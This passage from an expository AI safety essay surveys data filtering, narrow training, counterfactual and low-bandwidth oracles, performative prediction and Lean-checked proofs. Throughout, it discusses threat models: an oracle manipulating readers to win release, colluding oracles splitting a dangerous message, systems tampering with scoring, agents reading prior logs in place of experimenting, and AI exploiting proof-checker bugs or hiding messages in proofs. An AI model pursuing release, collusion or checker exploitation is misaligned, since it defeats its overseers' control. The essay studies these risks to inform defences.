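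Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which suggests that it would keep working as models grew, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

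In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of normal training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the deleted medical documents. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the model needed to predict as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, it needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The model also lost slightly more of its knowledge of biology. The protection still took little training to remove, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the model.

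Fine-tuning can also undo data filtering in specialised scientific models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data that excluded them. They then compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their rank correlation with the results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

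Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. Suitable text may be harder to get, since O'Brien and colleagues note that creating their test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000. Filtering gives limited protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who has the deleted data can fine-tune the model on it. The owners of a boxed oracle could prevent fine-tuning, but they would still have to give it information in their questions.

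### Learning one skill without the others

Some developers might want to build a system with only one skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found that a network sometimes cannot learn a narrow skill without training on a broader range of tasks.

They demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle. A network receives 64 bits and four switches, each assigned to a different set of four bits. When one switch is on, the network must output whether the number of 1s among that switch's bits is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 assigned bits together. The network is not given the assignments in advance.

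When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and combined versions together, 27 learned the combined version. When they trained 40 networks on the combined version alone, none learned it within two billion examples. The combined version is hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, and a partly correct choice gives almost no hint of the right one. Each simple version uses only four bits, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways. A network that has learned all four simple versions can get the combined answer from their results.

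Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The result shows that narrow training can fail even when the narrow skill is possible, but not how often this happens with useful skills. A system for choosing drugs, for instance, might learn well from trial records alone, or it might first need to learn chemistry, statistics and something about how doctors write their notes.

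Developers could instead train a broad network and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or removing the parts of a network that matter least to the skill they wanted to keep. In networks trained on two families of puzzles, the skills were often entangled. After heavy pruning and a little retraining, a network could regain the wanted skill and sometimes part of the unwanted one. They got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network on the wanted puzzles with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero. In their example, they could then prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill did not return.

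They also pruned a general language model with about one billion parameters to specialise it in Python code. A little further training restored the performance it had lost, using less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the network apparently had no distinct set of Python parts that the method could find.

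Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned language model had lost its other skills. Their experiment therefore supports pruning as a way to make a model smaller, but provides little evidence about whether pruning makes the model safer. A pruned model that programs well might also retain much of its information about people.

### Training on science alone

Some safety researchers would most like to withhold knowledge of people from AI systems. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a proposal called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a system only on technical problems and inspect its internal workings with specialized tools to check that it was not modeling anything else. Such a system might design a new material or prove a theorem, but it would have little of the knowledge needed to deceive the people who read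 its answers. It would also be much less useful for work that depends on understanding people, such as managing a company or negotiating a treaty.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out reasons to avoid giving AI systems knowledge of humans in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. One reason is that if a system can predict what its inspectors will approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that an answer is good, because the system may have chosen the answer to win approval. For example, inspectors learn more from checking a bridge design if the system that produced it knew about steel and wind but nothing about inspectors.

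The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues come close to this ideal. They learn from amino acid sequences, without any human language, and have no evident way to learn how to persuade anyone. They also can't take a question in English or explain a prediction. Developers could add these abilities by connecting a protein model to a general language model, but the combined system would contain the knowledge about people that the developers had tried to withhold.

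Keeping a science system from learning about people is harder if it can read, because people write scientific papers. Even a system that never reads biographies or novels would see arguments, attempts to persuade reviewers and corrections of other people's mistakes in those papers. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that a system could learn about people indirectly in this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that language models can infer a hidden value from clues scattered across their training data, even if no single document states it.

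O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data kept a model from learning precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents. In other experiments, filtering was less reliable at preventing tendencies such as producing toxic text. The researchers suspect that a model can show such tendencies without much precise knowledge. Manipulation may require both facts about particular people and general habits of persuasion. A filter could plausibly remove the facts, but the model might still learn the habits from any text that people wrote to convince each other.

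### Models trained on the past

Developers can also withhold everything written after a certain date to test what a system could discover for itself. Zhang reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test for general AI in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The model would have much to work with, including the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the geometry that Einstein later used and his theory of special relativity.

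Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a similar test with text from before 1900. The model had 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Zhang reports that the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing text that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the observations.

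The failure is hard to interpret, because an early cut-off date leaves less text of every kind. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently, while Hla's model had fewer than seven. Talkie, one of the largest historical models, comes closer to modern practice, with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930 (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Even so, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the untuned version of Talkie answered only 55.8% of easy school science questions and 35.6% of harder ones correctly, when guessing would score about 25%. A model that struggles with school science is a poor guide to whether a stronger one could discover relativity from the same books.

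Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that the obstacle is deeper because language models are structurally incapable of inventing new explanations. Einstein, in Zahavy's account, had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from examples and could not deduce its basic assumptions from anything already known, so the discovery required this third kind of reasoning. This account supports part of Yudkowsky's case, since it means that a thinker can propose the right theory before there is much evidence for it. The claim about language models is harder to defend. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang quotes Mullainathan as calling this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas from the existing literature.

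A successful rediscovery would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training data. Some archived texts are misdated, and a modern edition of an old book may include a new introduction. According to Zhang, one team's model with a 1930 cutoff could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI to read scanned pages because it can insert present-day facts into old text.

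*A Language Model from 1913* tests for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how well a model predicts descriptions of the events and whether the model can recall the events when asked. Historical models generally became worse at predicting the descriptions around their cut-off dates, as expected of models without leaks, but this measure could not rule out leaks. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, asking a modern model to ignore what it knows is even less reliable. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests based on texts from 1831 to 1930, includes questions that nobody could have answered at the time, to test whether a model declines to answer.

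Researchers can avoid misdated books by inventing a world with its own rules. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, puts AI agents in simulated worlds and tests whether they can discover the hidden rules by experiment. In some early runs, the agents could see logs of previous attempts and sometimes tried to read them instead of experimenting.

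## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Withholding information from an oracle does not change its goals, and it may need little information to write a persuasive answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) instead proposes two designs that change what the oracle is rewarded for or which answers it can give. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, and a low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list.

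Both designs start from a pessimistic model in which the box is perfect, the oracle maximises reward, and at least one of its possible answers, e, would eventually lead people to release it. Release earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle intelligent enough to find e will give that answer to any question. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst because nobody knows how persuasive a future system might be, and a design that is safe against an irresistible persuader is also safe against a weaker one.

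### Rewarding only unread answers

If operators always switch an oracle off before anyone reads its answer, it gains nothing by persuading its readers or by being right. The counterfactual oracle restores the reward for accuracy through random events called erasures, in which nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle. Most of the time there is no erasure, so the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends before people read the answer.

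Let E be the erasure event, and let I_E equal 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

If erasures happen with probability ε whatever the answer, the expected reward (written with 𝔼) is

𝔼[R] = ε · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The factor ε does not affect which answer is best. When E happens nobody reads o, so o cannot influence F, and the oracle faces an ordinary forecasting problem. With a suitable score, its best answer is 𝔼[F | E], the expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle now gains nothing by persuading people with the answer e, because they read e only after it has finished with zero reward.

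A suitable score is a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Squared error gives one. Writing μ for 𝔼[F | E],

𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (o − μ)².

The oracle can't control the variance, and the second term is highest when o = μ. For example, let F be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not, with a 57% chance of recovery. A forecast of 0.57 scores −0.2451 on average, and a forecast of 0.61 scores −0.2467. With some natural-looking scores, the best forecast is not μ. If the score is −|F − o|, a forecast of 0.57 scores about −0.49 on average and a forecast of 1 scores −0.43, so the oracle does best by forecasting that recovery is certain.

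### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the counterfactual design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was which company the question concerned. It learned only from erasures. When nobody read the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people did read it, investors and customers reacted. A company that would have made b then made

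0.7b + 0.6p,

where p was the forecast.

For the company with b = 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, but if people read that forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published forecast p comes true only if p = 0.7b + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75b, or 10.5. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that announcing it brings about the outcome it describes.

The network's error on unread answers fell to zero, but its forecasts were still too low by 0.3b when they were read. Averaged over the 26 companies, that is a mean squared error of about 19. More training cannot reduce this error, because the network never trains on the read answers.

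Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads its answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. The objection is strong when an investor wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast comes out, but weak when the forecast is meant as a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its predictions to keep them from coming true. If a hospital asks how many patients will catch an infection next month, the most useful answer may be the number to expect if the hospital gets no warning.

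*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. Operators would not have to discard real answers, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

### The price in questions

A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, but its operators must be able to score them automatically. They score only the answers that are erased before anyone reads them, and the quality of that scoring limits how good the other answers can be. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, for example, they learn something only if the hospital tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

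Feedback is also rare. If erasures happen 1% of the time, a hospital has to ask 100,000 questions to give its oracle about 1,000 scored answers. The hospital could make erasures more frequent, but it would then lose more answers.

The hospital also cannot simply ask again after an erasure. If it asked another oracle the same question and read that answer, the original oracle could predict this, and its best answer would describe a world in which people had read a forecast, which is what the erasure was meant to prevent. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the designs, a reader suggested that the oracle could assume that all its future answers would go unread too. Armstrong replied that with n questions this describes an event of probability εⁿ, in which users are probably behaving strangely out of frustration. At ε = 1%, the chance of three erasures in a row is one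 in a million. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeated questions.

Some questions that look impossible to score can still be asked indirectly. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions and gave an example about funding research teams. The funders promise that, if an erasure occurs, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and judge which did better. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to beat a random rival most consistently. The oracle doesn't need a definition of good research because it is predicting the funders' later judgement.

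Another entrant proposed asking for the best posts that an AI safety forum would publish over some future period. In an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. The answer would resemble work that people would have done anyway but arrive sooner, so it would be fairly safe as long as people write the posts. Other contestants worried that a hostile AI might take power in the world where no one sees the oracle's answer. An accurate oracle would then predict whatever that AI publishes, and people in the present would read it. Users who relay messages from one prediction period to the next could extend the danger back by decades. One precaution is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure. This would break the chain of messages, but an oracle could still pass on posts from a hostile AI that arose within a single period.

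### From the reward to the trained system

The safety argument depends on the oracle caring only about reward within the current episode. One reader of *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the message that gets it released, knowing that someone will eventually read it. Armstrong answered that the episode ends before anyone reads the message, so the oracle gains nothing. The reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that developers choose the reward and can define it to end with the episode.

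That defence settles what the reward is, but not what a trained system will pursue. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, describes the design in machine-learning terms. Each erasure is a training example, chosen at random after the oracle has answered, which gives the same protection as Armstrong's random checks of 2012. But training might still produce a system with another goal that happens to earn good scores. It might, for instance, try to tamper with the scoring program or the outcome itself. Such a system would look the same as a safe one until it had a chance to act. Only its motive keeps a counterfactual oracle from writing a manipulative answer, so if the motive is wrong, readers have no other protection.

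Separate groups could also undo each other's precautions. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay imagines several counterfactual oracles that use independent random numbers. When one oracle's answer is erased, people may still be reading another's. Suppose two oracles predict the profit of one of the companies above, their erasures almost never coincide, and investors respond to whichever forecast they can see. Each oracle then learns to predict 0.7b + 0.6p, where p is the other's forecast. For b = 6, both forecasts settle at 10.5, the self-fulfilling value, although neither oracle trains on an answer that people read. To avoid this, the groups would have to coordinate their erasures.

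Another reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle might expect similar oracles elsewhere to reason as it does. If it gives the answer that frees an oracle, the others have probably given that answer too, and one of them may already be free and about to release the rest. Giving the answer would be evidence of this rescue, though it would not cause it. An episodic reward does not obviously rule out this reasoning, because the rescue could come before the episode ends.

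### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle is a formal version of the informal output limits of 2012. Its operators write a list L of permitted answers, none of which is likely to free it. For general questions, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle would still prefer to give the answer e, but e is not on the list. This works even if the oracle's goals are bad, provided the operators have judged the list correctly.

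People read and act on every answer the oracle gives, so operators can also reward every answer. If the oracle has to name the stock that will rise most in a week, the reward could be 1 for the best performer, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced values for the stocks ranked between them. Operators can also reward answers according to their own later judgement, without ever stating the criterion. To guess unstated criteria well, an oracle must know a lot about the people judging it, and STEM AI was meant to exclude that knowledge.

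An oracle's answers can be self-fulfilling because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle announces one. Suppose the oracle is asked which stock will rise most. Stocks X, Y and Z would rise by 10%, 7% and 2% if it said nothing, and naming a stock adds two points to its rise. X is then the only correct answer, because Y would rise by only 9% if named, which is still less than X. If naming a stock adds five points instead, Y rises by 12% when named and beats X. X and Y would then both earn full reward, so the oracle partly chooses which stock rises most.

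The oracle's reward must again depend only on the current episode. If it also depended on later questions, the oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible outputs, but together they can produce 1,024 different 10-bit messages, which nobody has judged safe. If one of those messages would persuade its reader to release both oracles, each oracle has an incentive to supply its half.

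The operators can prevent this if they can check the first half of the answer independently. They run the first oracle, check its five bits, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. If they can score only the combined answer, both oracles have an incentive to produce the message that frees them. This design therefore suits questions that divide into separately checkable steps, but many difficult questions can't be divided that way.

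*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI systems may learn to collude because it benefits them, even if no developer intends it, and that many proposed safety methods rely on systems not cooperating. One such method, which Armstrong suggested in 2012, is to compare the answers of several oracles.

### Predictions that change their target

The study of such feedback has become a separate field outside AI safety. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, if a bank judges a borrower risky, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to the resulting changes in the data by retraining the model. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

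In the company example, an oracle that learned from published forecasts would predict 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, and approach 10.5. Retraining converges here because each change in the forecast moves the profit by only 0.6 times as much. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in general if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). Retraining can fail to converge if even one of these conditions is missing.

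A stable model may not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. With one choice of their parameters, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which exactly matches the chance of heads it produces. A forecast of 75% raises the chance to only 72.5%, so it is wrong, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because it makes the coin more predictable.

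Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show how serious this can become. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers withdraw their money. The real probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be honest, and both score −0.09 on average under squared error, so the score gives no reason to prefer the sound bank. A forecast of 100% beats them both. It raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and scores −0.054. A predictor that took its own influence into account and cared only about its score would announce the bank's certain failure.

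Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the remaining error arbitrarily small, but the rewards become very uneven. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. For three or more outcomes, some error remains under every proper scoring rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate two-outcome questions, in a model that also includes audits.

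A safer method is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the probabilities and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points, or close to them. Which fixed point they reach depends on where they start, not on which one scores best. The resulting forecast would be honest, but it might still be the 90% forecast of a bank run. Accuracy doesn't prove that a predictor is harmless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events even though no efficient test can distinguish their forecasts from the true outcomes.

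Ordinary training on past data does not reward a model for influencing what it predicts, since today's forecast cannot change last year's profits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways this influence could arise anyway. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers or markets might also keep the models that are most accurate in use, and so favour those that make their own forecasts come true.

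People respond to predictions, even poor ones. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and two while an AI predicted their choices. Over the rounds, people's choices diverged according to what the AI predicted, and its predictions became more accurate even though it followed a fixed policy and never updated them. The choices were artificial, but the result suggests that arbitrary forecasts can come true even if the system making them has no skill at manipulation.

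### Conditional forecasts and competing predictors

Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because publishing it changes the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. Any forecast above one half leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. A counterfactual oracle could still predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Boeken and colleagues instead ask for a forecast under each policy: many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay correct after publication, as long as publishing them affects cases only through the policy.

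But a predictor can still give a false prediction about one policy to steer the choice towards another. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good result, which action 1 gives with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. If it instead reports a probability of 0.2 for action 1, the decision-maker takes action 2. The predictor's expected score then rises to −0.562, because the result of action 2 is easier to predict.

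Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and rewarding each by the difference between its own score and the average of the others'. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that raises every predictor's score equally. Suppose one predictor gives the false forecast above, another gives an honest probability of 0.5 for action 1, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker takes action 1, and the first predictor scores −0.916 against the second's −0.693, a net loss of 0.223. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

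The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson also trained neural networks in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a setup that deliberately allowed them to be rewarded for influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks learned to manipulate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, the results kept improving, even when the competing predictions differed. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

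Zero-sum scores prevent predictors from gaining together only if their sole goal is the score. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's pessimistic model, release is worth more than any score, and one message could free both predictors. They would then have a reason to cooperate however the scores were divided. Hudson's method makes forecasts more honest, but it still needs some limit on the predictors' outputs or goals.

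### Reporting a range

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, and tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. In one example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. An oracle that picks one is making a decision about the founder's future with no basis in the question. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance. It is the smallest set that contains the probability that would result from every narrower answer a reader might take from it, including no answer at all.

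Under some conditions on how people react, the set is the range from the outcome with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the startup's chance with no forecast were 0.4, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.4. For the company with b = 6, the range is 6 to 10.5. If investors responded to the midpoint, 8.25, the profit would be 9.15, which lies within the range.

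The range is less useful to someone who needs a single number, and it can leave out better outcomes. The startup's range omits 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated forecasting from 0.4 never reaches them. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but its range in this example is 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to help the founder much. The rule also requires the oracle to predict how people would react to many answers it never gives. Only the published answer can be compared with a real outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how an oracle could learn the reactions to the others.

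## Systems whose answers are restricted to machine-checked proofs

A counterfactual oracle is safe only if it has the right motive, and a low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if its operators have judged every permitted answer correctly. For some questions, operators could avoid relying on either condition by accepting only answers that a simple program can check. The program would reject wrong answers, however persuasive they might be to a person.

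### Finding an answer and checking it

Someone looking for the two primes that multiply to 8,633 could divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would find 89 on the 24th attempt. Checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it widens quickly as numbers grow. For a product of two ten-digit primes, this method may require more than 400 million divisions, though faster methods exist. Checking the answer by long multiplication takes only 100 products of single digits.

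A person can check the factors without knowing how the other party found them or why it gave them, but has to state the task exactly. If the program tests only whether the product is 8,633, then 1 and 8,633 will pass.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing formal proofs. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof. Lean expands the proof into small steps, and a program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Authors can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

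The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what people intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it can exist because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

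A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will then accept a proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI translator that was given the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, an if-then statement with an impossible premise is true, so the wrong step became provable.

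People must therefore still read the statement and every definition it depends on, which can run to thousands of lines. At the time of Buzzard's post, one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state it. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. Buzzard thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. That is good evidence against accidental errors, since a garbled statement would probably be false, but it is much weaker evidence if an AI wrote the definitions so that its proof would pass.

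The main drawback of this restriction used to be the work of translating proofs into Lean. According to Hales, formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's version fits on one line:

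if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Alpöge therefore could not word the statement to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

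Lean users certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and that one checker took 28 minutes to accept it while another took just over three. Sutherland ran these checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, so the checks other people ran matter to anyone who distrusts Claude.

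Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models helped expose a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked to, but built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

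None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. Two days after the release, KIberblick reported that nobody yet understood the proof. Shorter versions may make it easier to understand. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful checks of a 76,000-line version.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In a larger release, only some answers came with a formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as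 three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive kind of chatbot reasoning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, which means the model made progress on roughly 9% of them.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. If they had included complete Lean proofs, Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

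Lean code attached to a paper does not always prove the paper's main claim. In a Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

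Some mathematicians hold back results until Lean has checked them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three results with Lean-verified proofs in September. He held back a fourth, about a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, because its verification had not finished.

### General systems behind a narrow format

These results are strong evidence that a system can be highly capable even if its answers are limited to a narrow format. A system that could answer only in Lean could still have settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

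These results are much weaker evidence about narrow systems, because the models that found the proofs were general. Claude also writes software and answers everyday questions, and OpenAI describes its model as an internal frontier model that it is working to release. The models also worked without the restriction while they searched. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, and OpenAI's model wrote ordinary papers as well as code. The results don't show whether a system trained only on formal mathematics, in the spirit of STEM AI, could have found the same proofs.

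A checked proof does not reveal the motives or other abilities of the system that wrote it. The proof checker would accept the same proof from a simple search program or from an agent that hoped to win its users' trust and be released.

A machine-checked proof can also carry far more information than the answer of a low-bandwidth oracle. A 62-gigabyte file has ample room for a message to its readers or an attack on the software that opens it. Operators could keep the proof sealed and release only the checker's verdict, which carries at most one bit, but mathematicians would then learn that the hypothesis is true without seeing the ideas behind the proof. The system would also still control which proofs it supplied. If it returned nothing, its operators could not tell whether the statement was false, the problem was too hard or the system was holding back.

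### From theorems to software

A program is a precise object, so people can prove theorems about what it will do. This used to be slow work. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts took years to prove that its 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires.

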